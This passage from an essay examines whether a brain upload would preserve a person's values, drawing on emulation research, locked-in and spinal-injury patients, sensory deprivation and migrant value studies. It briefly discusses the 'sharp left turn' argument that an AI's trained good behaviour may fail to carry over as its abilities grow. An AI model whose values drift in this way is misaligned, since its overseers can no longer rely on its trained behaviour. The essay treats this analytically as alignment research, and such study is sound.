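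Byrnes suspects that the learned distaste for oysters is a typical case, though it may not matter in itself whether uploads can acquire one. As another example, he mentions that an idea seems easier to recall if one was thinking about it three hours ago. He also points to a large class of receptors that set off chains of chemical reactions inside the cell. These reactions can act over almost any length of time, and can change which genes the cell uses, what it releases, and even the rules by which its synapses learn. Some lasting changes may be stored in the cell's nucleus, where a map of synapses would miss them.

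His other examples show how long it can take to discover such things. During suckling, certain neurons in the mother's brain release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses. Researchers knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to explain and had unusually easy access to the cells, but they still took decades to build a working model. Someone copying a whole human brain wouldn't even have a list of the behaviours to look for.

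Byrnes concludes that engineers will have to understand what the parts of the brain are for. If they know what a receptor does for the system as a whole, they can judge how leaving it out would affect the simulation, or find a substitute. Without that understanding, they won't know why their simulation doesn't match the person. The fly results are some evidence against his conclusion, since a very crude model got a surprising amount right with almost no theory of what the circuits were for. But the tests covered only immediate responses, and the model does not learn.

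Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists wiring that changes with activity, hormones, and some non-neuronal cells among the components that any brain emulation must have. No existing model has all of them.

### What is missing for humans

The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. A surgeon removed it during an operation for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but people had fully checked only 104 of them by the first release. Each took more than three and a half hours to check.

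Recordings of individual neurons are just as sparse. In one study, surgeons inserted fine probes into the brains of eight patients and recorded 596 neurons in total, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that nobody can currently switch chosen single neurons on and off in a living person, as researchers do in flies. In terms of the worked example, the laboratory has a few weak inputs and no way to apply a strong one. Researchers can study slices of surgically removed tissue to learn about the general properties of human neurons, but not about what is particular to one person.

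Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. In 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of real speed. But the group had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Asimov Press puts at five to ten times too few, so the simulation isn't a copy of a human brain.

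Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around the lack of recordings. Researchers would measure wiring and activity in worms, fish and flies, learn rules for inferring what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, and apply those rules to larger brains. This seems the most promising plan available. It also involves distribution shift, because rules learned from small animals would have to hold in the human brain, where nobody could check them neuron by neuron. A mouse upload would be a valuable intermediate test, though Zanichelli and colleagues warn that mice are not miniature humans.

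### How anyone could check the copy

Some people who think uploading is impossible argue that nobody could ever verify an upload. They cite a result in computer science that no general procedure can take any two programs and decide whether they give the same output for every input. They say that comparing a program with a person must be harder still, especially if inner experience also has to match.

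The result is correct, but it only rules out a method that works for every pair of programs. Engineers need to judge just one copy, over a limited lifetime, to a reasonable standard. Suppose an upload and the person agree in n test situations drawn independently from P, the range of ordinary life. If their true rate of disagreement in P were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. So 3,000 agreements in a row would be good evidence that they disagree in fewer than one ordinary situation in a thousand. Testers would also have to allow for how often the person answers the same question differently.

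This calculation gives no information about Q, the new conditions, because all the tests came from P. Testers could learn more by checking the model's parts. They could stimulate its neurons much more strongly than ordinary life does and compare the responses with those of living tissue. They could also silence groups of neurons in an animal and in its model, and see whether both lose the same abilities. These tests can detect more than conversation can, but they cannot reveal a component that is missing from both the model and the testers' list.

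The critics have a better argument about changes after uploading, because the usual scanning plan destroys the brain and leaves no original to compare the upload with. If an upload has become impatient after thirty years, the person might have aged that way anyway, or the learning rule might be faulty. Statistics about how people usually change would help only until uploads are older than any human has ever been.

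The people who run the computers would decide whether an upload was healthy, and they might be tempted to say it was when it agreed with them. This is a serious problem if the aim is to preserve the upload's values. A partial remedy would be for two teams to build emulations independently from the same scan and give both the same experiences. If the emulations diverged by more than chance would explain, at least one must be faulty. Both teams might still have left out the same thing, even if the emulations did not diverge.

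### Whether any level of detail is enough

The most sweeping objection is that no physical detail is too small to matter. Critics argue that everything that happens to a person's molecules, including during a meal or a cold shower, affects how the person thinks, so each approximation takes the copy further from the person. They reject the assumption that only a few molecular facts matter, and nobody knows how to work out exactly which ones do. Engineers could try to record them all, but measuring the position and velocity of every molecule in a brain would disturb or destroy it.

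Mandelbaum gives a more careful version in *Everything and More*. Drugs can make people calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing their wiring. Hormones such as testosterone and cortisol help predict aggression. In the worm *C. elegans*, chemical signals can change how every neuron and synapse works. He concludes that some psychological properties depend on details finer than the connections between neurons. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can accept this and look for the relevant functions at a finer scale, but that would require more measurement and put uploading further off.

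Mandelbaum's doubt about defining motivation by its role leads to a further worry that an upload without the relevant chemistry might want nothing, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. It might then have no real beliefs either, since a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. Mandelbaum imagines such uploads as giant calculators that nobody knows how to control. An upload like that would have no values at all, rather than a distorted form of the person's values.

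The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks finer detail would not help. In Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, based on a talk he gave in Vienna in February 2026, he accuses believers in uploading of mistaking their own abstraction for the mind itself. Uploading requires a mind that can be separated from the body, so they treat the mind as a pattern of rule-governed steps, abstracted from a continuous tangle of chemical, electrical and mechanical events. He compares the popular thought experiment of replacing neurons one at a time with the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians gradually replaced. New planks can do the same job as the old ones because a ship has a definite function and cleanly separable parts. The believer has to assume that the same is true of a brain.

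An uploaded mind probably doesn't need to reproduce every molecule of the original brain. A person stays the same person when the room warms from 20 to 21 degrees or there is dust in the air, although either change affects countless molecules. So whatever makes someone that person must depend on features that survive such disturbances. Similarly, an engineer can emulate a computer chip without knowing where each of its atoms is. If the relevant features are this robust, it should be possible to measure them, and a copy with small errors could still have them.

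The reply also weakens Jaeger's charge, though it doesn't refute it, by giving a reason to think that some abstractions capture what matters about a person. A simulated calculator really adds, but a simulated storm makes nothing wet, however accurate it is. Jaeger can accept that a person survives a warmer room and still hold that minds are more like storms. For values in the sense used here, an accurate enough simulation seems to be enough, since it would choose as the person would. But if valuing something also requires feeling, as Mandelbaum suspects, Jaeger's objection applies to values as well.

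The argument from sturdiness also leaves open which features are sturdy. They might be the connections between neurons, or the concentrations of chemicals that the body keeps steady. A critic of uploading pointed out that a room can warm by one degree without much effect, but a one-degree rise in the body's core can mean a fever. People withstand the warmer room because their bodies constantly work to offset the added heat. An emulation that left out this regulation might be much more fragile than the person it copied.

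The disturbances that people survive are also mostly brief and random, whereas a modelling error is constant and pushes in the same direction. If every simulated neuron is slightly too sensitive to a chemical connected with fear, the errors don't cancel, and the upload may be more timid than the original person. Everyone might still recognise the upload as the same person, even while it made choices that the original would have been ashamed of.

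## People cut off from their bodies and senses

Even an error-free brain model might go wrong if it had no body. In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Eli Dourado accepts that engineers may manage to copy a mind, but he predicts that lacking a body would drive nearly every upload insane. He is responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that copying brains is the most likely route to artificial intelligence.

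Human physiology evolved among hunter-gatherers and changes very slowly, and Dourado links much of today's mental illness to grain, sweets and days spent indoors at desks. An upload's physiology would not evolve at all. Losing the body is also a far bigger change than moving from foraging to office work, so he expects it to do more harm. Builders could supply some of what was missing, such as the signals a brain receives after plenty of sunlight and exercise. But Dourado thinks that for every factor they control, there will be perhaps thousands that nobody has considered.

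Dourado's claim goes further than the four-premise argument, which only removes a reason for confidence. He makes a prediction, so his claim is easier to test. But he assumes that larger changes do more harm, whatever the change is. That seems doubtful, since clean water and antibiotics also took people far from Paleolithic conditions and did them a great deal of good.

One participant in a forum discussion argued that physical needs mostly define people, so an upload that never felt hungry, thirsty or tired would not want human things and might lose all allegiance to humanity. An opponent replied that a comfortable student gives little thought to survival, and that people who cannot eat normally because of an illness are no less human. The opponent added that if some bodily experience turned out to be essential, the builders should include it.

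Being "disembodied" can mean losing the ability to move, the feeling of one's body, or nearly all sensory input. Illness, injury and experiments have caused each of these losses in people, with different results.

### Losing movement

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem that cuts off the brain's commands to the muscles. Patients are awake and can think, but they cannot speak or move, though most can still blink or look up and down. They communicate by code, for instance by blinking when a helper reaches the right letter. Most can still feel their bodies to some extent.

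The largest survey of well-being among people with locked-in syndrome is *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011). Patients rated their present life from −5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 patients analysed, 47 (72%) gave a rating of zero or higher, and the median in this group was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. Patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to rate their lives zero or higher.

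The 72% is probably too high. Bruno and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association, of whom 77 did not reply and 26 left out answers the analysis needed. Those 26 had more pain and less education than the patients in the analysis. The patients also needed a helper to fill in the form, and may not have wanted to tell that person they were miserable.

But Dourado's claim is about nearly everyone, so even a biased sample can count against it. If all 103 missing patients were unhappy, 47 of 168 (28%) would still have rated their lives at or above the midpoint between the worst and best they had known. Most unhappy people are also sane, so even this pessimistic figure doesn't fit the prediction that people cut off from their bodies will almost certainly go mad.

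A better objection is that about half of these patients had regained some speech, and 70% could move a limb a little. *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) describes 19 Polish patients who could move less. They were locked in by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Most answered questions by looking at letters on a screen or by blinking, over three or four hours. Eleven rated their lives above zero and eight below it, and five (26%) had clinically relevant depression. The five patients with no remaining physical function all reported a positive quality of life and no clinical depression. Five is a very small sample, but these patients came closer to having no body than anyone else in these surveys.

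Patients who are content in a given year might still break down later. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) compares ratings from 30 patients in 2007 and 2013. Ten gave the same rating both times, eleven a higher one in 2013 and nine a lower one. This is some evidence against a slow decline, although 28 of the original 67 patients did not return the second questionnaire. The study isn't an independent check on the earlier French survey, because both teams recruited through the same association.

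Locked-in syndrome can still be hard to live with. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that patients' well-being was mostly reasonable by the usual standards. But between 27% and 68% of patients, depending on the study, had thought about suicide or euthanasia. In the French survey, only half of the patients who called themselves happy wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

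### Feeling well and keeping one's values

Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients may have managed to reorder their needs and values, while the unhappy ones may have been unable to let go of the values of their earlier lives. If so, the surveys that are the strongest evidence against madness are also evidence of value change. This would also explain why patients who had been locked in for longer were happier, although the same pattern could appear if unhappy patients die sooner.

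Researchers call such changes "response shift". A patient may use the rating scale differently, change their idea of what a good life is, or care more about some parts of life and less about others. Using the scale differently needn't change what the patient would choose. Bruno's team tried to limit differences in how patients used the scale by tying it to each patient's own memories, so that a +3 would not simply mean "fine for someone in my condition". But nobody asked these patients what they valued most both before and after their strokes, so we don't know how many of them changed their values, or by how much.

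It is also hard to say whether people would endorse such a change, because healthy people judge the condition differently from those who have it. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, 35.8% of healthy people in one survey would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they became locked in, and another 38.9% were unsure. But all 19 of the Polish patients would have chosen their current life-sustaining treatment again. The earlier person was supposed to judge later changes, but someone who has never been locked in may imagine that life wrongly. Informed reflection would therefore have to include what patients report, though a healthy person might fully understand those reports and still not want to become someone who is satisfied with so little.

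Nizzi, Demertzi and colleagues (2012), in *From armchair to wheelchair*, asked about identity more directly by having 44 locked-in patients agree or disagree with 15 statements, such as "I still am the same person". Twenty healthy medical professionals answered as they imagined they would if locked in. Each answer scored between −2 and +2, with positive scores indicating a continuous sense of self. The patients' totals averaged +3 and the professionals' averaged −1.

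More patients than professionals reported continuity, but the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The patients' average of +3 is also modest on a scale from −30 to +30, and their scores varied widely (standard deviation 7). Only about a third of the patients the team contacted returned the questionnaire. The result still suggests that outsiders underrate how much people can continue to feel like themselves. But Nizzi and colleagues acknowledge that feeling like the same person is different from being the same person. An upload might therefore feel like the same person even if its values had been badly altered.

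### Losing the feeling of a body

A spinal cord injury can remove feeling and movement below the point of damage while leaving the brain intact. Its effects on personality are hard to study because people who suffer such injuries already differ from the average beforehand. Groups of people with these injuries have scored higher on extraversion and lower on conscientiousness than the general population, but this may be because sensation-seekers have more accidents.

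*Does spinal cord injury affect personality?* (2001) avoids part of this difficulty by using a standard personality test to compare identical twins in eleven pairs where only one twin had a spinal cord injury. The twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so most of what made one of them a risk-taker should be present in the other. Their scores did not differ significantly. However, a comparison of only eleven pairs will usually miss an average difference unless it is nearly as large as the ordinary spread of differences between twins. The study is therefore evidence against a very large change in personality, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

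People's interests are a little closer to their values than the general tendencies that personality tests measure, such as being sociable or careful. *Change in Vocational Interests after Spinal Cord Injury* reports on 117 men who completed an interest questionnaire about nine years after their injuries, and completed it again as they thought they would have before being injured. The researchers found tests that 14 of the men had taken before their injuries, and these suggested that the men remembered their old interests fairly accurately. This gives some support to patients who say they are much the same as before, because it suggests that they are not inventing the earlier self they compare themselves with. Interests do change somewhat, however. Researchers who tested 135 people three times, from about 50 days to 29 months after injury, found significant changes in average scores on two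 of six broad kinds of interest.

Life satisfaction tends to suffer, but less than most people expect. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. They averaged 2.96, against 3.82 for a comparison group. They also rated their past happiness higher than the comparison group rated theirs. Later surveys that followed people from before they became disabled found lasting falls in satisfaction, so adaptation is often incomplete.

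The sense of having a body changes more clearly. Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012), in *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 30 patients with 16 healthy people and found that the patients felt more detached from their bodies. *Towards multiple interactions of inner and outer sensations in corporeal awareness* describes people who regularly touch themselves to reassure themselves that they have a body and exist. Locked-in patients, who mostly keep sensation, tended to recognise their bodies as their own. So for an upload, steady bodily sensation may do more to preserve the sense of self than the ability to move.

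Feeling can also disappear without paralysis. At 19, Ian Waterman lost his sense of touch and of limb position below the neck. His muscles still worked, but at first he couldn't control them. He learned to walk again by watching his legs and thinking about each movement, which his brain had never had to do before. This took enormous effort, but he went on to have a career. However, he could use vision in place of the missing senses, and an upload with a badly made body might have no comparable substitute.

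### Losing almost all input

In the early 1950s, psychologists in Donald Hebb's department at McGill University in Montreal paid male students to lie on a bed all day and night. The students wore visors that let in light but no shapes, and gloves with cardboard cuffs that kept them from feeling things. A foam pillow and the hum of machinery covered most sounds. They got up only to eat and use the toilet. Although the pay was good, few stayed more than two or three days. The students did worse than others on mental tests, and many said they couldn't hold a train of thought. Many also saw things that were not there, from dots and patterns to whole scenes.

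The researchers also played recorded talks arguing that telepathy and ghosts were real. Isolated students moved further towards believing this than a comparison group did. This may matter more for uploads than the hallucinations do, because whoever controls a mind's only input may be able to change its opinions without editing its code.

Later work cast doubt on how much of this came from the lack of input. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put students alone in an ordinary lit room for four hours. They treated half of them as if the experiment were dangerous, with a medical history, a release form, a tray of emergency drugs and a "panic button". They told the others that they were just a comparison group. The first group showed more of the supposed symptoms of sensory deprivation. Other researchers found that hallucinations were rarer and milder than the McGill reports implied, and many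 people now pay to float in dark, silent tanks because they find it relaxing.

People choose to spend an hour in a tank and know when it will end, so the popularity of tanks is weak evidence about the effects of months of isolation. Expectation also can't explain everything, since the McGill students' boredom and restlessness were presumably real. It seems that people need varied input over days, but that suggestion and fear produced a good part of the dramatic effects. Even the McGill students still had light in their eyes, a bed beneath them, full stomachs and someone nearby.

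Nobody has good evidence about a mind with no input at all. Completely locked-in patients cannot move even their eyes. Researchers have communicated with a few of them through recordings of brain activity, but too few for a survey, and most of these patients can presumably still hear. If Dourado means an upload that receives no signals at all, the patient surveys do not refute him. An upload could end up in that state by accident. If it ran a thousand times faster than a human brain and lost its connection for an hour, it would spend almost six weeks of its own time without input.

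### What these people kept

All these people lost far less than a bodiless upload would. Their brains still received hormones through the blood. The vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, runs outside the spinal cord, so even people with broken necks still receive many of these signals. Half the respondents to *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* reported pain, which is evidence that their bodies were still sending signals.

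Every patient in the Polish study also lived with a main caregiver, and most patients in the first French survey lived with a partner. People surveyed years after becoming locked in are also mostly those who received good care and wanted to go on living. Rousseau and colleagues cite a death rate of 87% in the first four months after a stroke that causes locked-in syndrome, although early rehabilitation and better nursing have since reduced it.

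The claim that human wants depend on physical needs therefore remains largely untested. Locked-in patients clearly went on wanting human things, and in the earlier French survey, unhappy patients tended to be dissatisfied with their recreation and how much they got out. About 20 of the 67 patients in Rousseau's 2007 sample had feeding tubes, but a person fed through a tube can still feel hungry. People who feel little or no pain provide a better test. In 2019 doctors described a woman in Scotland who had felt almost no pain, and very little fear or anxiety, all her life. She had worked as a teacher and raised a family. So a person can lack one or two of these feelings and still want ordinary things. But her values developed without those feelings, and someone who lost pain, hunger, tiredness and fear together at fifty would be in a very different position. No medical condition seems to cause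 that while sparing the brain.

### Simulating a familiar body

The obvious response is to give the upload a body and surroundings like those it left. If x_t stands for what reaches the brain at moment t, as before, let b_t be the state of the body and its surroundings, and a_t the signals the brain sends out. A simulation then needs two more rules:

x_t = O(b_t)

b_(t+1) = B(b_t, a_t)

O determines what the brain receives from the body, and B determines how the body and surroundings respond to the brain. Recorded sensations could supply a realistic x_t, but without B nothing the upload did would have any effect. A frightened person may feel their heart speed up and become more frightened, and slow breathing can interrupt this cycle. An upload that received a recording of a calm heartbeat would never feel its heart speed up in alarm, and slow breathing wouldn't calm it.

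An upload would have to receive sight and sound as patterns of nerve signals that changed correctly whenever it turned its head. It would need similar signals for touch, balance and the position of its limbs, and signals from its organs for a full bladder, an empty stomach and a need for air. Hormones would have to rise and fall at their usual times, because they affect sleep, appetite, sexual desire and responses to stress. Much of this is ordinary physiology, but doctors usually measure hormones in the blood, not the amounts that reach each part of the brain.

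Dourado's thousands of unknown factors may be less of an obstacle than they seem. Sunlight, exercise and diet can affect a brain only through fairly few routes, chiefly its nerves and blood supply. Engineers who reproduced these inputs wouldn't need a list of everything in the outside world that had contributed to them. They wouldn't need to simulate a liver accurately either, so long as the simulated blood contained what a liver would have put there. But the simulation must also respond correctly to things the person never did while being recorded. A slight error in simulating a stress hormone would affect the upload every hour for years, much as a faulty neuron model would. Dourado is right to the extent that nobody would know in advance which omissions mattered.

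Company is harder to provide. Living friends could visit by video link if the upload ran at roughly their speed, and other uploads could share its surroundings. Simulated neighbours would either be crude imitations, which the upload would soon see through, or so detailed that they might themselves be people, created to keep the upload company. The patient surveys suggest that providing company deserves more effort than providing lifelike limbs. Among the French patients, recovering speech was associated with happiness, but none of the physical measures Rousseau's team recorded, such as needing a feeding tube, was clearly associated with it. Patients who relied on a yes-no code rated their lives lower than those who didn't, although this difference was no longer significant once the team adjusted for suicidal thoughts.

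### Whether a simulated body would count

Some philosophers and scientists hold that thinking is embodied, meaning that it depends on the body for more than the signals the body sends to the brain. Mandelbaum replies that embodiment restricts an upload's surroundings but not its hardware. This reply works better against some versions of the view than others.

On the sensorimotor version, seeing and touching are largely a matter of knowing how sensations change as one moves. This view has difficulty explaining locked-in patients, who perceive the world while hardly moving. A defender can reply that they still use what they learned when they could move, but then the body matters mainly for what they learned through it in the past. An upload would retain that learning, and a simulated body would let it go on moving. So this version gives little reason to think a good simulation would fail.

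The enactive version is less favourable to uploading. It holds that a mind belongs to a living system that keeps itself going, so things can go well or badly for that system. A paralysed person is still such a system. *The body social*, an enactive essay, objects to the explanation by Nizzi's team that patients feel the same because they keep a positive picture of their bodies. If that picture is in the brain, the actual body seems to contribute nothing. On an enactive view, a simulated body might be only another picture, because nothing the upload did with it would keep the upload alive. Builders could make the program depend on its own efforts, for instance by having it earn money for its electricity, but an enactivist may well reply that this is different from having a metabolism.

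Locked-in patients can't settle this dispute, because they still have living bodies. Researchers have reported that some find it harder to imagine movements or to recognise emotions, as one might expect if thinking draws on the body, but their brain damage could also cause these difficulties. An upload with an adjustable body would provide better evidence. If its judgement of other people's emotions got worse when engineers removed the feeling in its face, and recovered when they restored it, at least that ability would depend on signals that a simulation can provide. A committed enactivist could accept this result and still deny that the program has a mind, but the result would be directly relevant to what the upload chooses.

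### How long the answer lasts

A good enough simulated home would make premise 2 false. But the upload would still know that it was an upload, that backups of it could exist, that it didn't need to eat, and that someone outside could stop the rain. Hiding this would require constant deception, and the upload would then be applying its old values to a world that didn't exist.

The simulation also doesn't prepare the upload for leaving. Ten years of contented life in a simulated village would show only that the person's values hold up in a village. If the upload then took a job that required a new kind of body or a direct link to another mind, premise 2 would be true again. The upload could keep the village to return to and try each new condition briefly before committing to it. That would limit the damage from a bad reaction, but a slow change of priorities might go unnoticed during a short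 trial.

An upload also would not always get to decide whether to stay in the simulated village. Whoever paid for the upload's computing would also have to pay for the village, which Moravec's estimate suggests would need far more memory than the brain. An employer might decide that its uploaded workers didn't need the village or a full simulated body.

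## People moved into new societies and into modern life

Human minds have already left the conditions that formed them, as an upload would if it moved out of its simulated village. The human brain took roughly its present form more than 100,000 years ago, among small bands of foragers in Africa. People with much the same brain now live in cities, use contraception and play video games. Both sides of the dispute about minds in new surroundings cite this history.

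### The comparison with evolution

The comparison comes up most often in arguments about a "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly grow in every field at once while the good behaviour its makers trained into it fails to carry over. People who take the idea seriously often cite humans as a precedent. One of them tells a story about Ev, an imaginary designer who made humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on as many of their genes as possible. Ev couldn't put that goal into their heads, so she gave them hunger, pain, a sweet tooth, curiosity and a liking for company. These drives worked well in the Africa of the time. When Ev comes back today, she finds people taking drugs to suppress their appetite, preventing pregnancy and exploring imaginary landscapes from the sofa. Men don't bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm, even though donating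 could pass on more of their genes.

Critics of this reading point to how much has stayed the same. People still avoid pain and injury, even from cars, which their distant ancestors never encountered. They still love their children and seek company. One critic argues that the video games fit this pattern too, because curiosity presumably helped people practise useful skills, and many popular games exercise some. There are also about eight billion humans, so the design is a success if measured only by the number of gene copies.

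The two sides can't settle this with facts alone, because they would first have to agree on Ev's goal, and natural selection has no intentions that could decide it. If people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule that carried the same information, or if everyone became an upload, Ev might be delighted or appalled, depending on which goal the storyteller gives her.

The comparison also confuses departures from evolution's "aim" with changes in a person's values. A woman who uses contraception does something that natural selection would not have favoured, but she may be doing exactly what she has always wanted. Such departures are therefore no evidence that anyone's values changed. The question for uploads is whether one person's values stay the same after a move.

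Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains why the history of the species doesn't show this. People today grow up in the modern world and learn from it throughout their lives. None of them grew up as foragers in the Pleistocene and then moved into it. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, cautiously assuming two per second. He describes ancient and modern humans as different "training runs" of the same system.

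The evolutionary comparison contrasts adults with the same genes who grew up in different conditions, some as foragers and others in modern life. An upload would instead be an adult who grew up in one set of conditions and went on learning in another. The large differences between foragers and accountants show how much upbringing matters, but they don't show what would happen to an adult forager's values in an office job.

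An upload would still have human drives, and technology keeps finding more direct ways to satisfy them, from ice cream to social media to artificial companions. This could go much further in an upload, since engineers could supply the feeling of being among friends without any friends. But people don't simply follow their drives. Many have no wish to try cocaine, because they know what it would do to them, and some societies have turned against smoking after decades of heavy use.

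A participant in the same debate raised a more troubling possibility, that most people behave decently because others would punish them if they didn't. The participant cited factory farming, which nearly everyone is happy to pay for as long as they don't have to see it and nobody thinks less of them. Another participant replied that most people don't think factory farming is very wrong, in which case their conduct matches their values. Both explanations fit what people do now, so researchers would have to watch the same people as the expectations around them changed to tell the two apart.

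### What happens to migrants' values

Emigration comes close to that test. Migrants are cases of L(G, P then Q), because they formed their values in one society and then had to live in another. Most researchers in this field use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which divides values into ten kinds. Universalism, for example, is concern for all people and for nature, while benevolence is concern for the people one is close to. The others include security, tradition, conformity, achievement and power. People rate how important each value is to them, or how much they resemble someone who cares about it.

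Researchers rarely manage to measure people's values before they emigrate. A 2011 study by Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo did so with Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent whose families had lived in Russia for generations. A year after they moved to Finland, universalism and security had become more important to them. *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* reports on 136 of these migrants two years after the move. By then both values were falling back toward their earlier levels.

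In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues discuss why migrants to Finland came to value security more. The migrants probably didn't learn this from Finns, who do not value security especially highly. More likely, they cared more about safety because they felt less safe as newcomers. If so, the concern would naturally fade as they settled in. It would not make them a different sort of person, any more than checking the locks twice in a rough neighbourhood would. An upload might also become more concerned about its safety, but that concern might never fade if someone else could always switch it off.

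The rebound is encouraging, but a group average can return to where it started even if some people have moved up for good and others down. Dropout is also a problem in this kind of research. *The Mixed Blessings of Migration* (Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues, 2015) followed Ingrian Finns from 2008 to 2013, and its sample shrank from 225 people before the move to 155, then 133, then 85. Those who moved back to Russia or were unhappy in Finland may have been the hardest to reach. The migrants who remained in the study became more satisfied with their lives, but their self-esteem fell, so the move had mixed effects even on the simpler question of well-being.

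Ingrian Finns may also have had less adjusting to do than most migrants, because their families may have kept up some Finnish culture in Russia. Bardi and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much they kept.

Bardi's team compared three life changes that people had chosen. New police recruits had a different working day. Students had a different working day and new friends, and often a new place to live. Poles who moved to Britain experienced all of these changes, plus a new language, a new culture and unfamiliar public services. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new setting early on. Further change towards the values of the new setting was more evident when more aspects of life had changed, and was clearest among the migrants.

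The researchers suggest that this pattern arises because someone whose whole life has changed may have nowhere left to practise the values that no longer fit. By contrast, a police officer who loves independence can't exercise much of it on duty, but can still pursue it through hobbies. In an earlier study that Bardi and colleagues cite, people who had been through more life changes also showed more change in their values overall.

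This evidence counts against inferring that an upload's values would hold up because migrants' values mostly do. If more change in circumstances brings more change in values, an upload with a new body, new work and new company should change more than a Polish migrant in London. However, the team first measured its volunteers shortly after their circumstances had begun to change. Some of the early fit between values and circumstances may therefore have arisen because the volunteers' values had already changed, rather than because people choose lives that suit them.

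A new society can also change people's values indirectly, through their beliefs. Goodwin, Polek and Bardi (2012), in *Temporal Reciprocity of Values and Beliefs*, surveyed 172 Polish migrants soon after they reached Britain and twice more at nine-month intervals. They found that values and general beliefs about how the world works influenced each other over time. An upload would have to give up some general beliefs, for instance that death is final or that nobody can be in two places at once. Its values might well shift as a result, even if nobody tried to change them.

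### How large the changes are

*The Dynamics Of Changes In Value Attitudes In The Process Of Emigration* reports average ratings of ten values for people who moved to Russia from the Caucasus and Central Asia. The ratings, on arrival and 18 months later, are given in two sets that differ a good deal. Six of the ten values show the contrast.

| Value | First set, arrival to 18 months | Second set, arrival to 18 months |
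|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 4.4 to 4.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Universalism | 3.5 to 4.2 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Kindness | 3.5 to 3.6 | 1.3 to 1.2 |
| Achievement | 4.0 to 4.6 | 1.83 to 1.77 |
| Security | 4.7 to 5.0 | 2.5 to 1.1 |
| Tradition | 3.3 to 2.9 | 3.5 to 2.8 |

In both sets, conformity and universalism rose, tradition fell and kindness hardly changed. Security rose in the first set, where it was the most important value at both times, with conformity second. In the second set, security fell sharply, from second place to last, while conformity climbed from joint last to first.

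Values are priorities, so what matters is how each one moves relative to the rest. A person who starts rating everything a little higher has not changed any priorities. If r_i is the change in the rating of value i, its relative change is

r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_10)/10.

The average rating rose by 0.28 in both sets. If we subtract this from the changes in the first set, universalism rises by 0.42, tradition falls by 0.68, and security barely changes (+0.02), although the paper reports the rise in security as statistically significant. So moving to another country can change some priorities within a year and a half and leave others much the same.

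The collapse of security in the second set would be a remarkable change for adults in 18 months, and the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. In the general population, values are quite stable. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* followed adults for three years and found that their positions relative to one another were nearly as stable on values as on personality traits. Average values shifted slightly from materialism and self-interest towards concern for the group. Some change in migrants would therefore have happened at home too, and studies can't separate it out without a comparison group who stayed behind.

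Changes in values also tend to follow a pattern. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *The structure of intraindividual value change* draws on four studies that followed people over time in different countries and circumstances. When one value became more important to someone, the compatible ones rose slightly and the conflicting ones fell. This is evidence that new surroundings change a person's values coherently rather than at random, even if the change is for the worse. For example, someone who comes to care more about power will probably care less about equality.

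Many studies of migrants compare different people at a single time instead of following the same people. Rudnev (2014), in *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants*, relates migrants' values to both their country of birth and their country of residence, and concludes that values are highly likely to change after a move. *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants’ value assimilation* adjusts for age, gender and education and finds that immigrants in Europe still place more weight than natives on conservation, which includes values such as tradition and security (a coefficient of 0.33), but differ much less in their concern for others (0.05). Such surveys cover far more people than the Ingrian study, but migrants might have been unusual before they left, and the surveys can't show how much any one person changed.

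Something similar happens to people who enter modern life without leaving their country. In the 1960s Alex Inkeles and David Smith organised interviews with nearly 6,000 men in six developing countries, including farmers, recent arrivals in the cities and factory workers. Men with more years of factory work tended to be more open to new experience and more willing to plan ahead, and Inkeles and Smith argued that factory work had changed them as adults. Most of their evidence also compared different men rather than following the same men over time. Still, it suggests that values can change after childhood, which makes an upload's values less secure but also means that a person can learn to live in a new kind of world.

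### Wei Dai's account of human safety problems

Questionnaires cover priorities that people already have words for. An upload would also have to apply those priorities to questions nobody has faced. In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that people may be very bad at this. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* quotes Dai's suggestion to think of a human as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands". Such an AI has no clear idea of its ultimate goals and is safe only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

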